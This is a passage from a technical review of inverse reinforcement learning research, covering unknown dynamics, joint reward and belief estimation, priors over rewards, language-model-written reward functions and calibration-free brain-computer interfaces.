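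Route choice was a convenient first application because drivers know where a turn leads and a map supplies most of the dynamics. A learner in an unfamiliar environment has no such map. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues trained a model on the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers, using more than 100,000 miles of driving. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a global road network, with hundreds of millions of states and demonstrations. They improved the computation by compressing the road graph, dividing the work by area and starting the calculation from a better initial guess.

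### Learning without a model of the dynamics

A learner could estimate the dynamics by counting outcomes in the demonstrations, but the estimates would have the gaps described earlier. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) avoids estimating the dynamics.

One of their algorithms uses the fact that the value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of whatever the demonstrator did next. The demonstrations record both actions, so the learner can find the value weights that best satisfy this equation across all the recorded steps. This gives a fixed conversion from reward weights to value weights. The learner then searches for the reward weights whose values make the demonstrator's actions most likely.

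Their other algorithm leaves out the reward and directly fits a function Q that makes the observed actions likely. This is simpler and needs no planning, but Q is a value function, so it is tied to the dynamics in which the demonstrator acted. That suited their purpose of finding better policies for the same task.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis compared both algorithms with seven others that did know the dynamics, including maximum entropy IRL, using between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations.

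- In blackjack, with 201 states, the reward-based algorithm did better than every competitor. Several of the others never found a good policy, even with 10,000 demonstrations.
- On a grid of 32 × 32 squares, where 30% of moves went in a random direction, both algorithms came close to the best competitor, a method that constructs its own features. The value-based algorithm was slightly ahead of it when demonstrations were scarce.
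- In tic-tac-toe, the demonstrator played a perfect defensive game against a random opponent. Both algorithms learned policies that beat random opponents more often than the demonstrator did, and still never lost to a perfect one.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis suggest that their algorithms won because they solve a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. The tic-tac-toe result arose instead because their model allows for an imperfect demonstrator, while maximum entropy IRL, as they describe it, looked for a reward that made the demonstrator's play optimal. Knowing the dynamics is unlikely to have hurt the other algorithms. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a learner can manage without a model on small, familiar tasks, but weak evidence of how much a correct model helps.

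### Fitting rewards and dynamics to the same behaviour

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) treat behaviour as evidence about both the rewards and the dynamics. If an expert walks a long way round a forest, she either dislikes forests or expects trouble crossing them, so the learner can infer something about the forest even though it has never seen her enter it.

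They distinguish the reward function R, the true dynamics T and the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, written here as T_B. The probability of each recorded step is

π(a | s; R, T_B) × T(s, a, s′)

The left-hand factor is the chance that she picks action a, which depends on what she wants and what she believes will happen. The right-hand factor is the chance that the action really leads to s′. The algorithm multiplies these factors over all the steps and adjusts R, T_B and T together to maximize the product. In the town, the 70 turns are evidence about R and T_B, and if only 35 of those drivers reach the motorway, that is evidence about T.

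Herman and colleagues tested the method on a grid made from a satellite image. In open terrain, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped to one side. In forest, it succeeded with probability only 0.3, so the simulated expert had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer but more reliable routes. The learner had to estimate two reward weights and 45 parameters of the dynamics. It knew which squares were forest, so anything it learned in one patch applied to all the others.

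The main baseline was maximum causal entropy IRL with dynamics estimated by counting. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations to reach good estimates, and its dynamics were more accurate. When Herman and colleagues applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image without new demonstrations, the joint method again predicted the expert's behaviour best. Relative entropy IRL, which learns from sampled paths instead of a model, did worse than the main baseline on the original task.

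The simulated expert chose its actions using the exact formula in the learner's model. It also knew the true dynamics, and the learner was told so, which made T_B and T the same. The experiment shows that joint estimation makes better use of limited data, but it does not test whether the method can detect an expert's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics.

There is a reason to doubt that it could do so unaided. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) prove that behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from believed dynamics. Take any R and T_B that explain the policy, and replace T_B with any other dynamics T′. The reward function

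R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ [T′(s, a, s′) − T_B(s, a, s′)] V(s′)

then leaves every Q-value unchanged, and so produces the same policy. If the new dynamics make an action seem to lead somewhere better, R′ gives that action a correspondingly lower reward. The town has the same difficulty, since a weight of 0.85 with an open road and a weight of 1.69 with a road open half the time both explain 70 turns. Herman and colleagues' learner had less freedom than this, because it had only two reward weights to adjust and could check its dynamics against recorded outcomes.

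### Inferring mistaken beliefs from tasks with known rewards

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents the two-stage method mentioned earlier. The method first uses tasks with known rewards to learn a user's internal dynamics, which are her beliefs about how actions change the environment. It then infers her reward in a new task.

The algorithm fits a separate function Q to each known task to make the user's actions likely, and penalises any mismatch between Q(s, a) and the known reward plus the discounted value of the states that the candidate internal dynamics predict. All the tasks share the same internal dynamics, so one set of beliefs has to explain everything the user does. One task would not be enough, because if the user always headed for the same target, the belief that her action leads straight there could explain anything she did.

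Reddy and colleagues first tried this with simulated users on a 7 × 7 grid, where any square could be the target. The users were wrong about their controls. A button they thought moved them left might move them down. From 1,000 demonstrations per task, the algorithm accurately recovered the users' beliefs when the buttons were scrambled the same way on every square. The problem was harder when the scrambling varied from square to square. In another simulation, the user kept overshooting the target because it ignored inertia, an error psychologists have found in people's intuitive physics. The algorithm correctly inferred that this user thought the keys controlled velocity, when they actually controlled acceleration.

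Reddy and colleagues then tested whether knowing the beliefs helps to recover rewards from a simulated user with scrambled buttons. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, but it learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs instead. A version of Herman and colleagues' method, which had to infer rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the inferred beliefs. Part of the difference probably comes from the extra information in the tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that the problem then usually becomes too difficult.

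#### A test with twelve players

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The algorithm searched 100 random settings of the game's physics for the one under which the players' unsuccessful flying would have made the most sense. The best match was a slower game than the real one, with weaker forces.

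A computer assistant then helped the players. When a player fired a thruster, the assistant used the inferred physics to estimate where she expected the craft to go, and chose the real action that came closest to taking it there. This did not require information about which landing site she was aiming for. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players.

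With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is the only test with human users among these joint-estimation studies, and it supports the idea that a wrong model of the physics can describe people's mistakes better than random noise does. It is weaker evidence about what the players believed. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also play as if the game were slower and benefit from the help. Reddy and colleagues mention that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The study also did not use the algorithm to infer an unknown reward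 function from the players, so the full method has been tested only on simulated users.

### Assuming how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are

Tasks with known rewards are not always available. Wei and colleagues instead use a prior on how accurate the expert's beliefs are. Their algorithm maximises the average over all recorded steps of

log π(a | s; R, T_B) + λ log T_B(s, a, s′)

The number λ sets how much the believed dynamics have to agree with what actually happened. At λ = 0, the learner can attribute to the expert any belief that helps explain her actions. At a high λ, the learner assumes the expert knows her environment well.

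They illustrated the effect on a 5 × 5 grid, where a simulated expert travelled from the lower left corner to the upper right. In the true reward function, the upper right corner had a weight of 1 and every other square 0. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations of 50 steps.

| Learner | Weight given to the correct corner |
|---|---|
| Dynamics estimated first, then the reward | 0.36 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
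| Joint estimation, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

With λ = 0.001, the learner spread the reward over squares far from the goal. It also inferred diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, that the grid did not allow. The learner could not distinguish between a square being rewarding and its own overestimate of how easily the expert could reach the goal from there. With higher values of λ, most of the remaining weight was on squares next to the corner.

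Wei and colleagues compare the lowest setting to Herman and colleagues' algorithm. The comparison is fair when the believed and true dynamics are separate, because the recorded outcomes then don't constrain the beliefs. But in Herman and colleagues' experiment, the believed and true dynamics were the same, which makes their formula identical to this one with λ = 1.

A high λ also helps when the learner has to plan with its estimated dynamics. It keeps the estimate accurate where there are data. Elsewhere, the algorithm adjusts the dynamics to make the learner's own policy look worse, which discourages the learner from relying on actions whose outcomes it has never seen. Errors in the dynamics can greatly increase the learner's loss. In the bound that Wei and colleagues prove on this loss, the term for these errors grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

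They also tested two versions of the method on three simulated walking and running bodies, each with three sets of background data and 10 expert demonstrations. Their methods scored best in six of the nine settings and came very close in two. ML-IRL, which estimates the dynamics first and penalises the policy for entering uncertain areas, was clearly better in the remaining setting. But the scores measure how well the learner moved, not whether it recovered the expert's reward or beliefs.

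The right λ depends on the demonstrator, and it may not be possible to determine it from the data. In the town with the unreliable slip road, a high λ leads the learner to assume that the visitors know about the closures and to estimate w at 1.69. If the visitors don't know about the closures, the correct value is 0.85. Both accounts fit the 70 turns and the 35 arrivals equally well. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

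### Choosing environments that tell rewards apart

The learner in the town could find out whether w is 0.85 or 1.69 by changing the environment. Suppose it keeps the slip road open and puts up a sign to say so. About 70 of the next 100 visitors should then turn towards the motorway if w is 0.85, and about 84 if w is 1.69.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) automate this kind of choice in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner starts with a budget of demonstrations and a set of environments it could build, for example by moving the walls of a maze. In each round, it samples reward functions from its current posterior. For each environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret across these samples, which is the best it can do without learning more. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this lowest average regret is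 highest.

Suppose a treasure worth 1 is equally likely to be on the left or the right. In a maze with a single corridor that passes both places, the learner will find the treasure whatever it believes, so its regret is 0. In a maze that walls off both places, nobody can reach the treasure, so the regret is also 0. In a maze with a fork, the learner has to guess, and its expected regret is 0.5, so it asks the expert to demonstrate at the fork. Asking wherever uncertainty is greatest could waste demonstrations on squares that no sensible policy would visit.

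Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with three goal squares and several squares of lava. The expert always goes to the nearest goal, so watching her repeatedly in one maze would never reveal the other two. After three demonstrations in three well-chosen mazes, the learner had located all the goals and most of the lava. They also report that in simulations with continuous mazes and robots, choosing the environments reduced the number of demonstrations needed and produced reward estimates that worked better under new dynamics. Villin and colleagues' 2026 method builds on this work and adds the guarantee, described earlier, on the number of demonstrations.

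Environment design does not solve the problem of unknown dynamics, because the learner needs a model or simulator of every environment it might choose. The method also assumes that the expert understands each new maze as soon as she enters it. A person would need time to explore, and the learner could mistake her wrong turns for preferences.

### Tasks that require memory

In all the methods so far, the reward depends only on the current state and action. That is too simple for a robot that must collect a parcel and then deliver it, because reaching the delivery point is worth something only if the robot has already been to the pickup point. A *reward machine* records which stage of the task the robot has reached. It has a few nodes, one for each stage, and rules for moving between them when the robot reaches a place with a certain label, such as "pickup". The reward depends on both the node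 and the label. If the learner treats each combination of location and node as a single state, the task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again.

Earlier methods for inferring reward machines needed someone to supply the labels. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the labels along with the nodes and the rules, without observing any rewards. If the expert behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, the task must have been at a different stage each time. For example, a robot might leave a square to the north after arriving by one route and to the south after arriving by another.

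Every such pair of histories becomes a logical constraint, and a solver searches for labels and rules that satisfy all the constraints. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories add no further constraints once they are longer than the number of states times the square of the maximum number of nodes, which is 256 steps for 16 squares and 4 nodes. In their experiments, histories of 9 steps were enough.

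The experiments used a 4 × 4 grid on which the simulated robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring square. In one task, the robot had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. In the other, it had to patrol four rooms in order. In both tasks, the algorithm recovered the correct stages and grouped the squares correctly, apart from the names of the nodes and labels, which are arbitrary.

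The difficulty is the number of histories. For the patrol task, histories of up to 9 steps produced 414 million constraints and took up about 25 gigabytes. A more selective version of the algorithm starts with short histories, then queries only pairs of longer histories on which the remaining candidate machines disagree, preferring pairs that split them evenly. With the larger of two candidate samples, it found the correct answer in 96.6% of 30 trials, using about 292,000 constraints and roughly half the computing time. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates.

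Here the learner knows the dynamics of the grid but not the structure of the reward. It also has the simulated expert's exact action probabilities after every history it asks about. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from recorded behaviour, which would be harder with a human demonstrator. If someone leaves a room by different doors on two occasions, she may be at different stages of her task, or she may just vary what she does. An observer would have to see the same histories many times to tell which.

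## Simulated experiments on prior knowledge about rewards

A learner with a good prior over reward functions can need far fewer demonstrations. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations does not provide such a prior, so it has to come from other sources. Researchers have tried at least four: the intentions of the person who wrote the reward function, earlier tasks, how people have left their surroundings, and language models.

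All of these involve a trade-off between learning quickly and not ruling out the true goal. Suppose a robot in a kitchen with 64 objects has to work out which one a woman wants, and each movement it sees is twice as likely under her true goal as under any other. If it starts with all 64 equally likely, it needs ten movements to become more than 90% sure. If it considers only the four mugs, and she wants one of them, it needs five. But if she wants the teapot, the robot that considers only mugs gives the teapot a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. If the teapot stands next to a mug, her movements will fit that mug best, and the robot will become increasingly certain that she wants the mug. The robot with the broad prior avoids this mistake, but after three movements it gives the right object a probability of only 11%, so it may do nothing useful for a long time.

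### What the designer meant

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written function, which they call a proxy, as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations only. In their example, an engineer, Alice, is thinking only of grass and dirt when she programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The robot later meets lava, which she hadn't considered, so the reward her function assigns to lava is not evidence of what she wanted.

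The reward for a path is again a weighted sum of features, w·φ, here perhaps the number of squares of each terrain. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy w̃ if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights w in the training environment M:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ stands for the average features of the paths the robot would take in M if it followed the proxy, and β for how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

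P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ) over every proxy Alice could have written, where φ is the features that proxy would produce. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each proxy. In one of their approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice as if she had given β demonstrations with average features φ̃, and run maximum entropy IRL on them.

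M contains no lava, so the lava feature is 0 on every path there and the lava weight drops out of φ̃ and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. The robot does learn about grass, because Alice could have written a proxy that sent it across the grass and chose not to.

This uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour only if the robot plans for it. Suppose the target is ten steps away by a dirt path, or six steps away across an unfamiliar square. Each step has a reward of −1, and the square is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The square's average value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses it, for an expected total of −6 instead of −10. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, which are −16 for crossing and −10 for going round, so it goes round.

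Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. Robots that inferred Alice's intent and planned for the worst case entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like a target to one and like grass to the other. The robot could not know which sensor Alice's reward should rely on, so it headed for a target that both sensors agreed on.

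In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, just 50 numbers for each square that varied with the terrain. The designer's proxy came from a regression on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Many sets of weights fit those three terrains equally well but assign different rewards to lava, so the cautious robot still avoided it. The task was much harder when the proxy used a classifier that could recognize only the three safe terrains, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target before the robot evaluated it.

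The method is unlikely to work if its prior excludes every reward function close to the true one. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants. The robot also has to know which situations she considered. If she had thought about lava and decided it was harmless, a robot that believed she hadn't considered it would ignore her decision. The model of her mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic biases. No human designers took part in the experiments.

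### When caution leads to paralysis

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids whatever it doesn't understand will also avoid good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". In a very unfamiliar environment, every route may cross something new, and the robot may never set off. It is hard to judge from the lava test how serious this problem is, because dirt and grass made up 95% of each test map and there was usually a familiar way round.

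*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that the robot can look for the worst case in each state or over a whole path. The whole-path version is less pessimistic. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar squares, and the robot knows that one is worth +10 and the other −10 but not which is which. If it assumes the worst at each step, it values the two squares at −20 in total. If it must use one reward function for the whole path, the values cancel out to 0. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. Their robot works with a limited sample of reward functions, and the whole-path version needs a single function in that sample to capture the danger of every terrain.

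Worst-case planning compares each option with a reference point, which the designer also has to choose. If the starting state is worth zero under every candidate reward function, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If the reference point is the average behaviour in training, the robot tries to act as it would have in training. The training reference point worked best in a preliminary test, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. It would presumably help less on maps very different from the training ones.

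Their main hope is that the robot will ask Alice what the unfamiliar square is worth. If it can, half the time it crosses for +4 and half the time it goes round for −10. That averages −3, which is better than always going round (−10) or crossing blindly (−6). This is the most convincing reply, because asking reduces the uncertainty that causes the paralysis. But Alice has to be available and recognise what the robot has found.

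### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

People can often infer a stranger's goal from one or two actions. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to years of watching other people do similar things, and try to give a machine equivalent experience. They use *meta-learning*, which trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

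Their reward function is a neural network that turns an image into rewards. Let θ be its starting parameters, and let L_i(θ) measure how poorly the network explains some demonstrations of task i, using the maximum entropy model. For each training task, the algorithm first adapts the parameters:

θ_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

The gradient ∇L_i points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so the algorithm takes a step of size α in the opposite direction. It then measures the error L′_i(θ_i) on different demonstrations of the same task, and adjusts the starting point θ to make the sum of these errors as small as possible. From the resulting starting point, a few small steps reach a good reward function for any of the training tasks. Reward functions far from θ are hard to reach, so θ works roughly like the centre of a prior.

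Ordinary pre-training instead fits one reward function to do well on average across the tasks. In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, pre-training on all the tasks did worse than starting from random parameters. Each task used three objects from a set of 100, with one as the goal and the other two as obstacles. A typical object was an obstacle twice as often as it was a goal, so an average over the tasks was misleading about the current goal.

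The learner saw demonstrations on one map and then acted on another map with the same objects in different places. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the meta-learned starting point was clearly the best, even for objects that never appeared in training. A learner that started from scratch caught up once it had 20 or more demonstrations.

The second experiment used first-person images from simulated houses. The agent had to find an object or location, or carry an object to another room. It trained on 1,004 tasks and then saw five demonstrations of each new task.

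| Learner | Success in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on the average task | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| From scratch | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Meta-learned, before the demonstrations | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| Meta-learned, after the demonstrations | 77.3% | 82.6% |

The low scores before the demonstrations show that the prior helped mainly by making new evidence easier to use. Learning with the prior beat starting from scratch by about 12 percentage points in familiar houses and 6 in new ones, although the tasks differed between the two sets.

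Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that the learner can plan with known dynamics. The new objects and houses in the experiments depart only mildly from the first assumption, and no experiment included a completely new kind of goal. A poor starting point makes the true reward harder, but not impossible, to reach. More demonstrations would probably correct it, but the learner would then lose the benefit of needing only a few.

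### Evidence from an unbroken vase

A robot can infer what people want from what they have left undisturbed, such as an unbroken vase or an untrodden carpet. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. Alice was walking around the room before the robot arrived, and the vase is still intact, so she was probably taking care not to break it.

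To use this evidence, the robot considers everything Alice might have done before it arrived:

P(s₀ | R) = Σ_h P(h | R)

Here s₀ is the state the robot finds, and the sum runs over every history h that could have ended there. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, models Alice as Boltzmann-rational, as in maximum causal entropy IRL, and searches for the reward function that makes s₀ most likely. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the one Alice specified.

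Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, with a 50% chance of breaking the vase on each crossing if she is careless and a 1% chance if she is careful. The vase would survive all ten crossings with probability 0.1% if she is careless and 90% if she is careful, so finding it intact raises the probability that she is careful from 50% to 99.9%. After a single crossing, it would rise to only 66%. If the vase stands in a corner where she never walks, it survives either way and the robot learns nothing about how careful she is.

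In small simulated rooms, Shah and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ways of avoiding damage. One penalises any change to the features of the room, and the other penalises actions that make other states harder to reach. All three saved the vase. But in a room with a moving toy train, the robot penalised for changing features immediately stepped on the train, because a broken train stays in one place. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The new method inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and its robot supplied the other battery, which both penalties discouraged. When Alice specified no task and the new method's robot found two apples in a basket, it picked more.

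The method fails when the robot makes the wrong assumptions about the past. In one room, the vase was far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. The robot knew where she had started, so it inferred nothing from the vase and broke it. When Shah and colleagues instead used a broader prior, with every starting place equally likely, some of Alice's possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

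The robot also has to assume how long Alice was there. If it assumes too short a time, it has little evidence about what she wants. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates what she wants done, since collecting only two apples in 100 steps would suggest that she doesn't care much about apples. People also want some things that no one had to bring about. For example, the robot would not infer from the oxygen in the air that Alice wants to breathe.

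All these tests rely on known dynamics and on features that Shah and colleagues specified by hand. A robot that does not know how apples get into baskets cannot tell whether Alice put them there. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this knowledge with learned models that simulate a person's actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, its algorithm reproduced a skill when given a single state from an agent that performed it optimally.

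### Language models that write reward functions

Language models have learned from a huge amount of text about what people want and how they get it. In 2023, researchers began using this knowledge to write reward functions. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called Text2Reward, which turned a written description of a goal into Python reward code, with a person giving feedback. Another system, Eureka, automated the search for better rewards by generating a batch of reward functions, testing each by training an agent, and starting the next batch from the best one.

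These systems receive the goal in words, so they don't have to infer it. The language model supplies extra rewards that guide an agent towards the goal, such as a bonus for picking up a key. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that these extra rewards can help a lot or do harm. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for grid puzzles and measured how often the trained agents succeeded, averaged over ten runs.

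| Puzzle | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After revision | Reward written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The first attempts varied widely in quality. One reward function for the key-and-door puzzle gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, solving the puzzle only about 5% of the time. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, fifty steps forward add up to the same amount. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that neither Text2Reward nor Eureka restricts rewards to that form. The paper instead has the model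 give each state a score between 0 and 1 and uses that score as the state's potential, so a bad score cannot change the best policy.

Wang and colleagues had the language model revise each reward function using results from briefly training an agent on it, along with warnings about typical mistakes. With only the results, success fell to 68.6% on the key-and-door puzzle and 11.5% in the corridor. With a fixed list of typical mistakes but no diagnosis of the current function, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from what the researchers knew about bad reward functions. They also ran a stricter comparison with three language models, including Claude Opus 5, giving each model the same instructions and list of mistakes for its first attempt as for its revisions. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple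 comparisons.

#### Tasks the model is unlikely to have seen

The grid puzzles are a public benchmark, so the language models may have learned about them in training. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore devised two new tasks for Ant, a simulated four-legged body. In one, Ant had to lie on its back with its feet in the air, and in the other it had to run to a checkpoint and return. Their system stores reward functions and their training results in a tree, and the language model revises or combines the promising functions.

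Agents that received a reward only for success scored 0.12 on lying down and 0.05 on the return trip. They scored 0.64 and 0.52 with Eureka's reward functions, and 0.73 and 0.82 with RF-Agent's. These are large gains, especially since the language model was GPT-4o-mini, which was small and already old by 2026. The goals were new, but the simulator and the body were familiar. The model could also read code that labelled the body's position, speed and orientation, and it could try many reward functions and see how well each worked. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can help with a new goal in a well-labelled environment, but it does not test an environment whose signals the model cannot interpret.

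#### Inferring the goal from demonstrations

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model to infer the goal as well. Suppose a robot has learned a reward function by watching someone pack a paintbrush, and then comes across modelling clay. The learned reward may give clay an arbitrary value, much as the reward models in trained AI systems can fail on new inputs. GIFT shows the language model what the person did alongside paths she did not prefer, and asks what she was trying to do. The answer might be "pack art supplies". For each new object, the language model then decides whether it serves this purpose. If it does, the robot treats it as a paintbrush, and otherwise as a distraction, so it can keep using the old reward function:

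R_new(path) = R(f(path))

where f replaces each new object with its familiar counterpart.

In simulated tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, Amin and colleagues measured how often the reward function correctly predicted which of two paths the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% at packing a bag or filling a drawer, and by 7% at carrying a mug or sweeping up a spill. A method that compared images could mistake a dish scrubber for a paintbrush, and a method that compared words could mistake a toothbrush for a paintbrush. GIFT also did better than the same language model without an inferred intent, so the demonstrations added information beyond general knowledge. GIFT gave similar results in two tasks with a real robot arm.

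GIFT depends on the language model describing the person's intent at the right level of generality. If the model describes the intent as setting aside painting supplies, GIFT treats the clay as a distraction. Amin and colleagues report that the level can vary unpredictably, and GIFT doesn't measure its confidence or decline to act when confidence is low. Someone packing presents for her sister might also choose a paintbrush and a sketchbook, and the robot could then add the clay without asking.

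## Experiments in which the meaning of the feedback is unknown

Suppose a teacher says a word after each action a robot takes, in a language the robot does not know. If the robot knew the task, it could learn what the word means from when the teacher says it, and if it knew what the word means, it could learn the task. But it lacks both the reward function (the task) and the feedback model (what the word means). A computer that reads brain signals has the same problem, because the signals for "right" and "wrong" differ from person to person.

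Engineers usually avoid the problem with a calibration phase. The machine performs actions already known to be right or wrong, records the person's response to each, and learns to tell the two kinds of response apart. This can take hundreds of actions, and the person often has to repeat the calibration because her signals change over time.

### Letting each possible task label the signals

*Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (2011) describes a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate the task and how the teacher gives feedback at the same time. The learner starts with some signs whose meaning it knows and uses them to work out what new ones mean. The tests were simulations.

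*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) describes a brain-computer interface (BCI) that isn't told in advance which brain signals mean "correct" and which mean "wrong". The learner starts with a list of possible tasks and a way to perform each one. For each task, it labels every signal "correct" or "wrong" as if the person had that task in mind. Signals with the same label should resemble one another if the task is the true one, whereas the labels for a false task mix the two kinds of signal. The researchers had earlier tried a similar idea on a robot that received spoken feedback.

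For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor with five squares, numbered from left to right, and the teacher wants it to go to either square 3 or square 5. The robot makes four moves, and after each one it measures the pitch of the teacher's word on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Move | Pitch | Label if the target is 3 | Label if the target is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 2 | correct | correct |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | wrong | correct |
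| 4 to 3 | 8 | correct | wrong |
| 3 to 2 | 9 | wrong | wrong |

If the target is 5, the "correct" signals have pitches 2 and 3 and the "wrong" ones have pitches 8 and 9, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. If the target is 3, the "correct" signals have pitches 2 and 8 and the "wrong" ones have pitches 3 and 9, so a teacher would have to use almost the same range of pitches for both meanings. The robot concludes that the target is 5 and, at the same time, that a low pitch means "correct".

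To turn this into a probability, Grizou and colleagues fit a bell curve to each group of signals and measure how much the two curves overlap. The overlap ρ lies between 0 and 1. After each new signal, the learner recomputes ρ for every task and multiplies that task's score by 1 − ρ:

L(task) = (1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂)(1 − ρ₃) …

Each task's probability is its score divided by the total over all tasks. When the two curves have the same variance, ρ is exp(−d²/8v), where d is the distance between their averages and v is the variance. In the corridor, ρ is practically 0 for target 5 and about 0.986 for target 3. If the robot started scoring only after the fourth signal, target 5 would have a probability of 98.6%, just below the 99% that Grizou and colleagues required before the learner settled on a task.

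The method fails if the possible targets are the two ends of the corridor. Every move towards one end is a move away from the other, so switching the target swaps all the labels. The signals form the same two equally well-separated groups for either target, so the robot cannot tell which group means "correct". Grizou and colleagues suggest adding a "stop" action that is right only at the target. If the robot stops on square 3, it has made a mistake whichever end the teacher wants, so it can learn what "wrong" sounds like from the pitch of the teacher's next word.

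The learner also has to choose informative actions. A move from 2 to 3 is right for both targets in the table, so on its own it does little to distinguish them. In simulations using brain signals recorded from ten people, a learner that always pursued the most probable task never identified a task within 400 actions. A learner that explored based only on its uncertainty about the task also did poorly. The best learner favoured actions for which the expected signals differed between the possible tasks, which also takes into account its uncertainty about what the signals mean.

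### Experiments with brain signals

Grizou and colleagues tested the method with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Unexpected events produce a characteristic response in a person's EEG called an error-related potential. Four users watched a cursor move around a 5 × 5 grid and mentally judged each action as right or wrong. Any square could be the target, and the cursor had a "target reached" action to break the symmetry.

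Each user did five runs of 200 actions, with a new target each time. The learner identified the right target in all 20 runs, after 85 actions on average (range 47 to 157). At one action every three seconds, 85 actions take just over four minutes, whereas the usual 300 to 600 calibration examples would take 15 to 30 minutes.

The 20 successful runs came from four people, and runs by the same person are not independent. If they were, 20 successes in 20 runs would rule out a true success rate below about 86%, at 95% confidence. Counting people instead of runs, four successes out of four rule out only the possibility that the method works for fewer than about 47% of users. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can work, but weak evidence about how often it would.

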